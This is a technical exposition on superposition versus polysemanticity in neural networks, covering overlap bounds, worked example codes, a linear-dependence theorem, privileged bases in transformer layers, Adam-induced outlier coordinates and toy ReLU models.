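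For five features in two dimensions, the minimum is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Elhage and colleagues' networks sometimes arranged five features as a regular pentagon, which reaches this minimum. Each direction has two neighbors at 72 degrees, with inner products of 0.31, and two more distant directions at 144 degrees, with inner products of −0.81. The squares of these four inner products add up to 1.5, so the total for all five directions is 7.5. Other arrangements can also reach 7.5, such as three directions 120 degrees apart plus two at right angles, even though the last two don't overlap.

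Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, describe an arrangement of five features in three dimensions whose total is slightly above the minimum of 3.33. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails are an antipodal pair on a third axis. The triangle contributes 1.5 and the pair contributes 2, for a total of 3.5. The nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, which are not quite equal. Rotating the axes or relabeling the features leaves these eigenvalues unchanged.

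A skewing map can change the total overlap, but the same minimum applies in any axes if we rescale the columns to length 1 afterward. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum is 90,000, or 9 per feature. If the features are independent and have equal variance, a readout along a feature's own direction picks up, on average, at least nine times as much variance from interference as from the feature itself.

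Better linear readouts reduce the error, but under the same assumptions, Shi and colleagues' bound for arbitrary linear readouts implies an average R² of at most m/n. This limit is 10% here and 50% in the antipodal example, which has two features in one dimension. Numerical measures of superposition, such as capacity and packing degree, build on these overlaps and recovery rates.

### The count depends on the list of features

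The number of columns in W depends on what we list as features, not on the axes. Suppose a layer has six neurons and sorts books by language (French, German or Polish) and genre (crime, romance or poetry), with one neuron for each language and each genre. With these six features in six dimensions, W is the identity and there is no superposition.

Someone else might instead list the nine conjunctions as features, such as French crime and French romance. The column for French crime is (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the sum of the French and crime directions. Each book has exactly one of the nine features, and the new W produces the same activations as the old one. But there are now nine features in six dimensions, and their columns are linearly dependent, since French crime plus German romance equals French romance plus German crime. Every conjunction overlaps another, and a nonlinear decoder can recover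 each of them perfectly, for example with ReLU(French + crime − 1). The same layer is now in superposition by every definition above.

If we list all 15 features, the activations no longer determine W. We could set the columns for the conjunctions to zero and count six represented features, or set the columns for the languages and genres to zero and count nine.

A book has two nonzero values on the list of six languages and genres but only one on the list of nine conjunctions, so sparsity doesn't favor the shorter list. A better test is to leave Polish poetry out of the data and then show the network some. With the list of six, the new activations can be predicted from the Polish and poetry columns, while the list of nine has no column for Polish poetry.

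Not every list of features is acceptable. If French crime had its own direction in the network, unrelated to the sum of the French and crime directions, six columns could not reproduce the activations. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear at all depends on what one takes the features to be.

### Adversarial attacks follow the inner products

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would not. Stevinson and colleagues studied adversarial examples in small networks that take a list of evidence values and pick the class with the most evidence. In the simplest version, each class has one value. The network compresses the list x into a vector h = Wx, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and scores class k by the inner product of h with a readout vector r_k.

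An attacker pushes the network from class j toward class k by adding δ to the input, which raises the score of k relative to j by (r_k − r_j)ᵀWδ. For a given length of δ, this increase is largest when δ is proportional to Wᵀ(r_k − r_j). In the trained networks, each class's readout vector was close to its column of W, so the best change to the evidence for class i is roughly proportional to w_i·w_k − w_i·w_j, the difference between two entries of the Gram matrix.

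If the class directions are orthogonal, the best attack from class j to class k raises the evidence for k, lowers it for j, and doesn't change it for any other class. If there are five classes whose directions form a pentagon, numbered in order, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for classes 1 to 5 in proportion to −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. The evidence for classes 3 and 5 therefore changes more than the evidence for classes 1 and 2.

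Rotating the hidden layer changes how every neuron responds but preserves all the inner products, so the best attack stays the same. The formula Wᵀ(r_k − r_j) gives the same result even under a change of axes that skews the space, as long as the readout vectors change to compensate, because the network then computes the same scores.

The attacks that Stevinson and colleagues found by following gradients closely matched the formula, with cosines of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The match was looser in image classifiers. For a vision transformer with ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck, but only 0.16 with a ten-dimensional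 one. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability, but not necessary.

The inner products also explain when an attack on one network works on another. When the evidence was uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data pushed the networks toward the same arrangement, up to rotation, 98% of attacks transferred.

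## How the two notions are related

Superposition requires at least one neuron to be polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons can exist without superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls polysemanticity local because it can be demonstrated by studying a single neuron, and superposition global because demonstrating it conclusively means identifying more features than there are neurons.

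Ivanitskiy and colleagues argue from the pigeonhole principle that if there are more features than neurons, some features must share a neuron. A slightly longer argument also shows when a change of axes can remove every polysemantic neuron.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that every feature on the list has a nonzero column in W, and call a neuron polysemantic if its row has two or more nonzero entries. This definition ignores cutoffs and treats all the features as unrelated. If no neuron is polysemantic, then the feature directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

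1. Every feature has a nonzero column, so at least one neuron responds to it.
2. That neuron responds to no other feature. Different features therefore occupy different neurons, and n is at most m.
3. The inner product of two columns adds up, over all neurons, the product of their entries. No neuron has a nonzero entry in both columns, so the inner product is zero.
4. Nonzero vectors at right angles to each other are linearly independent. If c_1 w_1 + ... + c_n w_n = 0, taking the inner product of both sides with w_1 leaves c_1 times the squared length of w_1, so c_1 is zero. The same goes for the other weights.

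If a layer's feature directions are linearly dependent, at least one neuron must be polysemantic. Changing the axes doesn't prevent this, because the directions remain linearly dependent. A layer with more features than dimensions must have dependent directions, so it has a polysemantic neuron in every set of axes.

For the converse, suppose the n feature directions w_1, …, w_n are linearly independent. We can add m − n vectors to make a basis of the whole space. Let B be the square matrix with these m vectors as its columns, starting with w_1, …, w_n. B sends the i-th axis to w_i for each i ≤ n, so B⁻¹ sends each feature direction to its own axis. In the new axes, n neurons respond to one feature each and the rest respond to none.

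If the directions are also orthogonal, a rotation is enough. When the directions and the extra vectors all have length 1, and each extra vector is at right angles to everything else, B is an orthogonal matrix, and so is its inverse. If two directions are not orthogonal, no rotation can work, because step 3 requires orthogonal directions and rotations preserve inner products. Chan describes the orthogonal case, in which a rotation leads to interpretable axes. Having fewer features than neurons does not guarantee such a rotation. The directions for French and dogs, for example, are 60 degrees apart, so they need a map that skews the space.

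Polysemanticity is defined relative to one set of axes. Superposition means that every set of axes has a polysemantic neuron, which happens exactly when the feature directions are linearly dependent.

### Code A: four polysemantic neurons, no superposition

A Hadamard matrix is a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal. Dividing a 4-by-4 Hadamard matrix by 2 gives a code for four features on four neurons:

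| | "in French" | "mentions a dog" | "is a recipe" | "rhymes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| neuron 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| neuron 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| neuron 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

All four neurons are polysemantic because each responds to every feature with equal strength. A French recipe produces the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) and a rhyme about a dog produces (1, −1, 0, 0), so neuron 1 has the same activation for both.

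The layer as a whole loses no information. Each column has length 1, and any two columns have the same sign on two neurons and opposite signs on the other two, so they are orthogonal. For the French recipe, the inner products of h with the four columns are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which are the correct feature values. The ratio of features to dimensions, n/m, is 1. This matrix is its own inverse, so multiplying the activations by it again puts each feature back on its own neuron.

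Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this a trivial way for a representation to be distributed, because rotation doesn't change the geometry. He adds that it cannot be demonstrated with neurons that are only on or off. In code A, for example, a text whose only feature is French sets every neuron to 0.5, while a French recipe sets the first two to 1 and the others to 0.

### Code B: one polysemantic neuron, with superposition

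Code B also has four neurons, but it represents five features. Three have their own neurons, and the other two form an antipodal pair on the fourth:

| | "in French" | "mentions a dog" | "is a recipe" | "rhymes" | "cites a statute" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| neuron 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Only one of code B's four neurons is polysemantic, but the code represents five features, so n/m is 1.25. A ReLU decoder can recover all five features unless a text both rhymes and cites a statute. Code A has four times as many polysemantic neurons as code B but less superposition.

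Multiplying code B by the matrix from code A, which is a rotation in the broad sense, gives:

| | "in French" | "mentions a dog" | "is a recipe" | "rhymes" | "cites a statute" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| neuron 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| neuron 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| neuron 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Every neuron now responds to all five features. The code still has five features in four dimensions, with the last two columns pointing in opposite directions and every other pair of columns orthogonal. The same matrix thus raises the share of polysemantic neurons from 25% to 100% in code B and lowers it from 100% to 0% in code A, without changing n/m in either.

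### Which features can have their own neuron?

Barez and colleagues illustrate superposition with a diagram in which every neuron axis overlaps with several feature directions when there are more features than dimensions. Code B is an exception because three of its neurons each respond to only one feature.

The exception depends on how the feature directions are arranged. In any set of axes, a neuron's activation is the inner product of h with some vector u. The neuron responds only to French if u is at right angles to every other feature direction but not to the French one. Such a vector exists exactly when the French direction is not a weighted sum of the others. In code B, the directions for French, dogs and recipes each meet this condition, but the direction for "rhymes" is −1 times the direction for "cites a statute", so neither feature can have its own neuron in any set of axes.

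In the triangle of red, green and blue, each color's direction is minus the sum of the other two, so every neuron responds to at least two colors, whichever axes are chosen. In the pentagon, a neuron's axis can be perpendicular to at most one of the five directions, so every neuron responds to at least four features.

More generally, suppose that any m of the n directions are linearly independent, as randomly drawn directions almost surely are. A neuron axis can then be perpendicular to at most m − 1 of them, so every neuron responds to at least n − m + 1 features. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, each neuron responds to at least 9,001 features, although many of the responses may be tiny. Barez and colleagues' picture is therefore right for such arrangements in every set of axes.

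### The four combinations

If every nonzero entry counts, three of the four possible combinations exist:

| | no superposition | superposition |
|---|---|---|
| **no polysemantic neurons** | one feature per neuron | impossible |
| **polysemantic neurons** | code A | code B |

The first half of the theorem proves that the combination is impossible. But researchers who study trained networks ignore entries below some cutoff, and the combination can occur when those entries are ignored.

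A layer with 400 neurons can represent 800 features while every neuron counts as monosemantic, if entries below 10% of the largest are ignored. Suppose 400 of the features have a neuron each, and the other 400 lie along the columns of a 400-by-400 Hadamard matrix divided by 20. Each of these columns has 400 entries of 0.05 or −0.05, and its length is 1 because 400 × 0.05² = 1. Every neuron then has one entry of size 1 and 400 entries of size 0.05, which fall below the cutoff of 0.1.

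This code also does not need unusually large overlaps. Each feature with its own neuron has an inner product of 0.05 or −0.05 with each spread-out feature, and all other pairs are orthogonal. The squared inner products add up to 800, the minimum for 800 unit vectors in 400 dimensions.

Narrow layers don't allow this. If all columns have length 1 and there are more features than neurons, at least one feature has no entry that is the largest in its row. For every neuron to count as monosemantic, all of that feature's entries must be below 0.1. Since the squares of those entries must add up to 1, the layer needs more than 100 neurons. Language models have much wider layers than that. Pythia-70M, the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, has 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer.

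The word "unrelated" in the definition of polysemanticity allows a second exception. Suppose a neuron's activation rises for dog heads facing left and falls for dog heads facing right. If these are separate features, they form an antipodal pair and are in superposition. But most people would say the neuron detects which way a dog is facing, and wouldn't call it polysemantic. The theorem guarantees that some neuron responds to several features, but those features may be related.

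### Python code and romance novels

Features in superposition don't have to be spread over several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues call a feature "distributed" if its direction doesn't lie along a single neuron axis. Whether a feature is distributed depends on its column of W, while whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on its row. Every feature in code A is distributed, yet there is no superposition. Two features in code B are in superposition, although none of its features is distributed.

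Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. This makes 200 features in 100 dimensions. Every neuron is polysemantic, but each feature uses only one neuron.

If both features raise the activation of the neuron they share, they have the same direction, unlike the antipodal pair in code B. An activation of 1 on neuron 1 could then come from either feature, and no decoder with only these 100 neurons as input can determine which. However, the residual stream might also encode whether the text is Python or a romance novel, and later layers can use that to distinguish the two features.

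For example, let p be 1 for Python code and 0 for a romance novel, and let the activation h_1 of neuron 1 range from 0 to 1. A later neuron can compute ReLU(h_1 + p − 1). This equals h_1 on Python code and 0 on a romance novel. Another neuron can recover the romance feature in the same way, using a context value that is 1 for romance novels. This works because the two contexts never occur together.

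Some definitions of superposition, such as the one in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, require that the features be recoverable. Whether the example meets such a definition depends on the decoder's input. If Python code and romance novels are equally common, and each neuron's two features are equally common within their respective contexts, a decoder given only the 100 neurons gets an R² below 0.5 for each feature. If the layer also includes two dimensions for the context, a nonlinear decoder can recover all 200 features from 102 dimensions, so the features still far outnumber the dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that each feature could then be called distributed, as a combination of its neuron and its context.

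### No formula from one to the other

In some families of codes, the share of polysemantic neurons determines n/m. For example, if every neuron holds either one feature or an antipodal pair, n/m is 1 plus the share of polysemantic neurons. This formula gives the correct value of 1.25 for code B. But it gives 2 for both code A, where the true value is 1, and the rotated version of code B, where the true value is still 1.25.

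Trained networks don't follow a single formula either. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five hidden neurons on ten features of decreasing importance, applying a ReLU to each hidden neuron. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest loss. Their descriptions of these networks give the following counts:

| Chance that a feature is nonzero | Features represented | Polysemantic neurons | n/m |
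|---|---|---|---|
| about 50% or more | 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 |
| about 20–50% | 6 | 2 of 5 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 7 | 3 of 5 | 1.4 |
| 12% | 7 | 4 of 5 | 1.4 |
| 5–8% | 8 | 5 of 5 | 1.6 |
| 4% or less | 10 | 5 of 5 | 2 |

Polysemanticity and superposition tend to rise together in these networks, but neither determines the other. Two networks have the same ratio of 1.4 but different numbers of polysemantic neurons. In two others, every neuron is polysemantic, but the ratios differ.

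Once every neuron is polysemantic, the share of polysemantic neurons cannot rise, but n/m can. Olah discusses a dense code, borrowed from Thorpe (1989), in which each colored shape turns on a different combination of four on-off neurons. There are 15 combinations with at least one neuron on, and each neuron is on in eight of them. With 15 colored shapes, all four neurons are polysemantic and n/m is 3.75, compared with 1 in code A. A decoder can still identify every shape as long as only one appears at a time.

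## Which layers have neuron axes that mean something

Calling a neuron polysemantic assumes that the neuron axes are meaningful. In some layers, the network's computation depends on those axes. In others, the axes are only the coordinates used to store the activations, and an engineer could replace them without changing the network's outputs.

A layer has a privileged basis if the architecture or the training treats its neuron axes differently from other directions. We can test the architecture by changing the layer's axes and adjusting the neighboring weights to compensate. If the network still computes the same outputs on every input, the old axes were one of many equivalent choices. Yao and colleagues argue that any quantity that changes under such an adjustment is a property of one set of weights, not of the function the model computes. The number of polysemantic neurons is such a quantity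 in layers where every rotation can be compensated for in this way.

The existing weights must be able to absorb the rotation. You can rotate any layer by inserting a matrix R after it and Rᵀ before the next step, but this adds new operations to the network.

### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream of a transformer passes the test for every rotation if the model uses RMSNorm, as Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT*. RMSNorm rescales the residual-stream vector x to a fixed length before a block reads it. Ignoring a constant factor, it computes x/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. A rotation R preserves lengths, so

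RMSNorm(Rx) = Rx/‖Rx‖ = R(x/‖x‖) = R RMSNorm(x).

For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8), and the 37-degree rotation used earlier takes that to (0.96, 0.28). Rotating first gives (4.8, 1.4), which also has length 5, so RMSNorm turns it into (0.96, 0.28) too.

Attention and MLP blocks both read the stream through one matrix, W_in, apply some nonlinear operation σ, and write the result back through another matrix, W_out. (These are weights of the network, unlike W, which holds the feature directions.) With biases b_in and b_out, a block computes

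x_new = x + W_out σ(W_in RMSNorm(x) + b_in) + b_out.

To make the stream carry Rx instead of x, change the weights as follows:

- Multiply every embedding vector by R.
- Replace each W_in with W_in Rᵀ, and leave b_in alone.
- Replace each W_out with R W_out, and each b_out with R b_out.
- Replace the final matrix U, which turns the stream into scores for the next word, with U Rᵀ.

The block now reads W_in Rᵀ RMSNorm(Rx) = W_in RᵀR RMSNorm(x) = W_in RMSNorm(x), the same input as before, so σ gives the same result. The block writes that result back multiplied by R, so the stream becomes R x_new. The same argument applies to every later block, and at the end U Rᵀ cancels the rotation.

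Many models also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale after normalizing. W_in can absorb this scale before the rotation. Older models often use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this subtraction singles out one direction, (1, 1, ..., 1). Ashkboos and colleagues convert such a model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the embeddings and the weights that write to the stream.

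Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to compress models. They rotated the activations onto their principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and then deleted the least important coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters, and LLAMA-2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99% of their performance on tasks they had not been further trained on.

Stretching the stream doesn't work in general. If we double the first coordinate of (3, 4), normalize, and then halve the first coordinate, we get (0.42, 0.55) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The result is about 0.69 times the correct length, but the same procedure gives the correct answer for (0, 5). Because the error varies from input to input, no fixed weight matrix can correct it.

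Every permitted rotation of the residual stream therefore preserves the angles between feature directions, but it can change how individual coordinates respond. If a residual stream used code A, which has four polysemantic neurons, an engineer could rotate it to give each feature its own coordinate without changing the model's outputs. If it used code B, a rotation could change how many coordinates were polysemantic, but the stream would still represent five features in four dimensions.

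### What a ReLU allows

The neurons inside an MLP layer are different, because a nonlinear function σ acts on each of them separately. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) asked for which invertible matrices A there is a matrix B such that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. When B exists, the network can apply A before σ and undo B in the next layer's weights. For ReLU, they found that A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number.

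Three kinds of test input are enough to prove this. Let e_i be the vector with a 1 for neuron i and zeros elsewhere, and let a_i be column i of A.

1. For x = −e_i, ReLU(x) is zero, so ReLU(−a_i) must be zero as well. Hence A has no negative entries.
2. For x = e_i, the condition becomes ReLU(a_i) = Be_i. Since a_i has no negative entries, it is also column i of B, so B = A.
3. For x = e_i − e_k, the condition becomes ReLU(a_i − a_k) = a_i. If a_i and a_k both had a positive entry in the same row, the left side would be too small there. Each row of A therefore has at most one nonzero entry.

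An invertible matrix of this form can only reorder and rescale the neurons, which preserves polysemanticity, as shown earlier. Polysemanticity in a ReLU layer is therefore the same in every set of axes that the architecture allows, so it is a property of the network.

Other nonlinear functions usually allow even fewer changes. Godfrey and colleagues show that a sigmoid allows only reordering, and Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, report the same for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Many recent language models use SwiGLU layers, in which each neuron multiplies a linear value by a nonlinear "gate". *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that one can rescale the linear value and compensate in the output weights, provided the gate stays fixed. The factor can be negative, so the sign of a SwiGLU neuron is arbitrary, but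 its axis is not.

These results assume a fixed number of neurons. Theus and colleagues also allow a ReLU neuron to be split, because ReLU(x) = ReLU(0.3x) + ReLU(0.7x). Suppose a layer holds five features in four dimensions. Splitting one of its neurons adds a fifth neuron without changing the function. The ratio n/m falls from 1.25 to 1, but the five directions still span only four dimensions and remain linearly dependent. In such a layer, counting neurons can miss superposition that the rank of W reveals.

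Godfrey and colleagues also tested the theory on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. Random reordering and positive rescaling reduced accuracy significantly less than a random rotation, which the later layers could not fully undo.

### Inside an attention head

The choice of axes is freer in some parts of an attention head than in the residual stream, and more restricted in others. The head scores pairs of tokens by the inner product of a query vector and a key vector, so applying any invertible map S to the queries and (S⁻¹)ᵀ to the keys leaves the scores unchanged.

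The head then uses the scores to compute a weighted average of "value" vectors, and an output matrix writes the average to the residual stream. If we replace every value vector v with Sv, the average is also multiplied by S, and we can cancel this by multiplying the output matrix by S⁻¹. Individual coordinates of the queries, keys and values therefore have no special meaning, and even the angles between feature directions can change. But S cannot make linearly dependent directions independent, so it cannot remove superposition here either.

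Most current language models encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which restricts this freedom. RoPE divides the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that S can then only rotate and rescale within each pair. For a head with 128 dimensions, the number of free parameters in S falls from 128² = 16,384 to 128. A single query coordinate still means nothing, but a pair of coordinates does have meaning because each pair rotates at its own speed. RoPE doesn't affect the values, so *GaugeQuant* (2026) can still rotate them freely.

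Sharing keys between heads also restricts the choice of axes. In LLAMA-2 70B, 64 query heads share eight key heads, and query heads that share a key head must use matching axes. By Morrow's count, this reduces the free parameters for queries and keys in each layer from 1,048,576 to 131,072, and RoPE reduces them further to 1,024. Different heads cannot mix their coordinates in any of these models, because each head computes its own attention weights.

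| Place in the transformer | Permitted changes of axes | Is polysemanticity a fact about the function? |
|---|---|---|
| residual stream with RMSNorm | rotations, uniform scaling | no |
| ReLU neurons | reordering, positive rescaling | yes |
| GELU neurons | reordering | yes |
| values in one head | any invertible map | no |
| queries and keys without RoPE | any invertible map | no |
| queries and keys with RoPE | rotation and scaling within each pair | no for single coordinates, but the pairs are fixed |

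### Random directions and rotated units

Even when the architecture gives the neuron axes a special role, training may not make use of it. Experiments have to determine whether neurons in trained networks are easier to interpret than other directions, and early ones had conflicting results.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons, and did the same for random directions in the same layer. They used a handwritten digit classifier and AlexNet, an early image classifier. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common with each other as the images for a neuron. For example, one random direction in the digit classifier picked out digits with a particular loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the neuron axes were no better than random axes for studying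 what a layer represents.

However, they judged the images by eye and looked only at the strongest activations. A direction that mixes features can easily pass such a test, as neuron 1 would in the layer rotated by 45 degrees.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual judgment with a score. Their images had labels for objects, materials, textures and other concepts. Most labels marked exact pixels, but those for textures and scenes applied to whole images. For each neuron, they selected the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They counted the neuron as a detector for a concept if the area these regions shared with the regions labeled for that concept, divided by the total area the two covered, exceeded 0.04.

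They then applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations produced smaller drops. The rotated activations contained the same information, since the next step could undo the rotation. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested. This is much stronger evidence than a visual comparison, although the score only counts concepts that people had labeled.

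If ReLU makes the axes special, removing it should remove the effect of rotation. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on three ImageNet classifiers. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable neurons in an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each residual block. The number did not drop in a ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU, and it rose in a ConvNeXt model, which also has no ReLU there. Even before rotation, both models without the ReLU had far fewer neurons that matched a concept. These results fit the theory, but three models are too few to establish a general rule.

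### Outlier coordinates and Adam

Tim Dettmers had found that a few residual stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This was unexpected because the residual stream has no such nonlinearity, which suggests that its coordinates would look like random directions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value.

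To avoid relying on a threshold, they measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should follow a roughly Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector of 1,280 coordinates with only one nonzero has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and randomly rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3.

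Elhage and colleagues then tested several explanations. They ruled out LayerNorm because a model trained with a version of RMSNorm had outliers at least as extreme. They also considered whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was the cause, but randomly rotating a trained model, as described above, barely changed its loss.

They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. When all the layers used the same rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream but remained in the axes the layers computed in. When every read and write had its own rotation, only weak traces of them remained. Both models performed as well as the original, so transformers don't need special coordinates in the residual stream to work well.

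This left the training algorithm as the most likely cause. Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, divides the update to each weight by a running measure of that weight's gradient size. Suppose the gradient for two weights is steadily (3, 4). Gradient descent steps along −(3, 4), but Adam steps along −(1, 1) because it scales both components to the same size. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam steps along −(1, 0), which is −(0.6, 0.8) in the old axes. Adam's path therefore depends on the axes in which the weights are stored, while gradient descent's path does not. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively, because they had reached that conclusion by ruling out other explanations.

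Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested whether Adam causes a privileged basis in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is convincing evidence that Adam caused the outliers in that model. They mention only early evidence from sparse autoencoders that Adam aligns features with coordinates, and they do not explain how it does so.

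Training can make some coordinates of a residual stream special, even though the architecture treats all orthogonal axes alike. The outlier coordinates are real properties of the trained weights, and they matter for storing activations with fewer bits. But another set of weights could compute the same function without them. High kurtosis also doesn't show that a coordinate is monosemantic, since an outlier coordinate may respond to several features.

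### Orthogonal features that interact

Polysemanticity matters in a nonlinear layer because the nonlinearity can make orthogonal features interact when they share a neuron. In a residual stream it is largely superficial, and studying only the feature directions is mostly enough.

If we rotate the layer with French on neuron 1 and dogs on neuron 2 by 45 degrees and then apply a ReLU to each neuron, an English text about a dog produces (−0.71, 0.71) before the ReLU and (0, 0.71) after it. Rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5), which looks like a text that is half French and half about a dog. Without the rotation, the ReLU would have left (0, 1) unchanged. The two feature directions were orthogonal in both cases, so the error comes entirely from the features sharing neurons.

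The error also depends on which features are present together. If a French text mentions a dog, the rotated activations are (0, 1.41), the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back correctly gives (1, 1). Mentioning a dog lowers neuron 1's output by 0.71 if the text is in French and has no effect on it otherwise. A description that lists only the feature directions and their angles leaves out this interaction.

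A network can use such interactions to compute new features. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(French + dog − 1), where each feature is 0 or 1, is active only for French texts that mention a dog. Before the ReLU, the neuron responds to both features, but its output represents only their conjunction. Whether a researcher judges a neuron to be polysemantic can therefore depend on whether they look at its value before or after the ReLU.

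The neuron axes determine where features can interact, but features that share a neuron don't always interact. If feature values and weights are never negative and there is no bias, the input to a ReLU is never negative, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged. The neuron then acts as a linear sum, and orthogonal features can still be read out exactly.

### A toy network with a ReLU on its hidden layer

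*Toy Models of Superposition* includes two versions of its basic network. In the simpler one, the hidden layer is linear, with h = Wf, and rotating it doesn't change the output. In the other, h = ReLU(Wf), and the output is ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of biases. The hidden ReLU gives the layer a privileged basis, which the trained networks use.

The networks with ten features and five neurons described earlier are of this kind. When features are dense, each represented feature has its own neuron. As features become sparser, they begin to share neurons, until every feature uses a pair. (Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident during training, even when there are enough of them for all the features.)

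In an idealized version of this arrangement, each feature has a weight of 1 on its own pair of neurons and 0 on the others, and every output bias is −1. If only the feature on neurons 1 and 2 is active, with value 1, the hidden activations h are (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The inner product of h with a feature's column is 2 for the active feature, 1 for the six features that share one neuron with it, and 0 for the other three. After subtracting 1 and applying the output ReLU, the network outputs 1 for the active feature and 0 for all the others.

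This code works poorly when two features are active together. If the feature on neurons 1 and 2 and the feature on neurons 3 and 4 both have value 1, the hidden activations are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). The network correctly outputs 1 for both, but it also outputs 1 for the four features on pairs (1, 3), (1, 4), (2, 3) and (2, 4). The code also misses any feature with a value of 0.5 or less. Trained weights are less regular, but the example shows why sharing neurons this way helps only when features rarely occur together.

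The antipodal pair, which works well in a linear hidden layer, would fail in a ReLU layer. If h = ReLU(French − dog), an English text about a dog gives h = 0, and no decoder could recover the dog feature from that neuron. So the nonlinearity affects which forms of superposition are useful.

### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

Storing more features than a layer has neurons is easier than computing more functions than it has neurons. A task called compressed computation was meant to show that networks can learn to do the latter. A network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons receives 100 sparse inputs and must output the ReLU of each. A network without superposition could compute 50 of these functions perfectly and ignore the other 50.

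Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, recount how the interpretation of this task changed. Braun and colleagues introduced it in 2025. Their trained network had a lower error than the simple solution, which learns half the functions (50) and ignores the rest, so its neurons seemed to be computing more than one function each. But the network had a residual connection, which carried the inputs around the hidden layer. Later that year, Bhagat and colleagues showed that this connection was equivalent to changing the target from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes different inputs. The mixing term explained the network's advantage. Without the residual connection, training with the usual squared error produced the simple solution.

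A layer of 50 ReLU neurons can compute the ReLU of 50 inputs perfectly only if each neuron responds to exactly one input, so the 50 functions cannot share neurons. A perfect solution satisfies W_out ReLU(W_in x) = ReLU(x), which requires W_out to be invertible. Multiplying both sides by its inverse gives ReLU(W_in x) = W_out⁻¹ ReLU(x). By Godfrey and colleagues' result, W_in can then only reorder and rescale the inputs.

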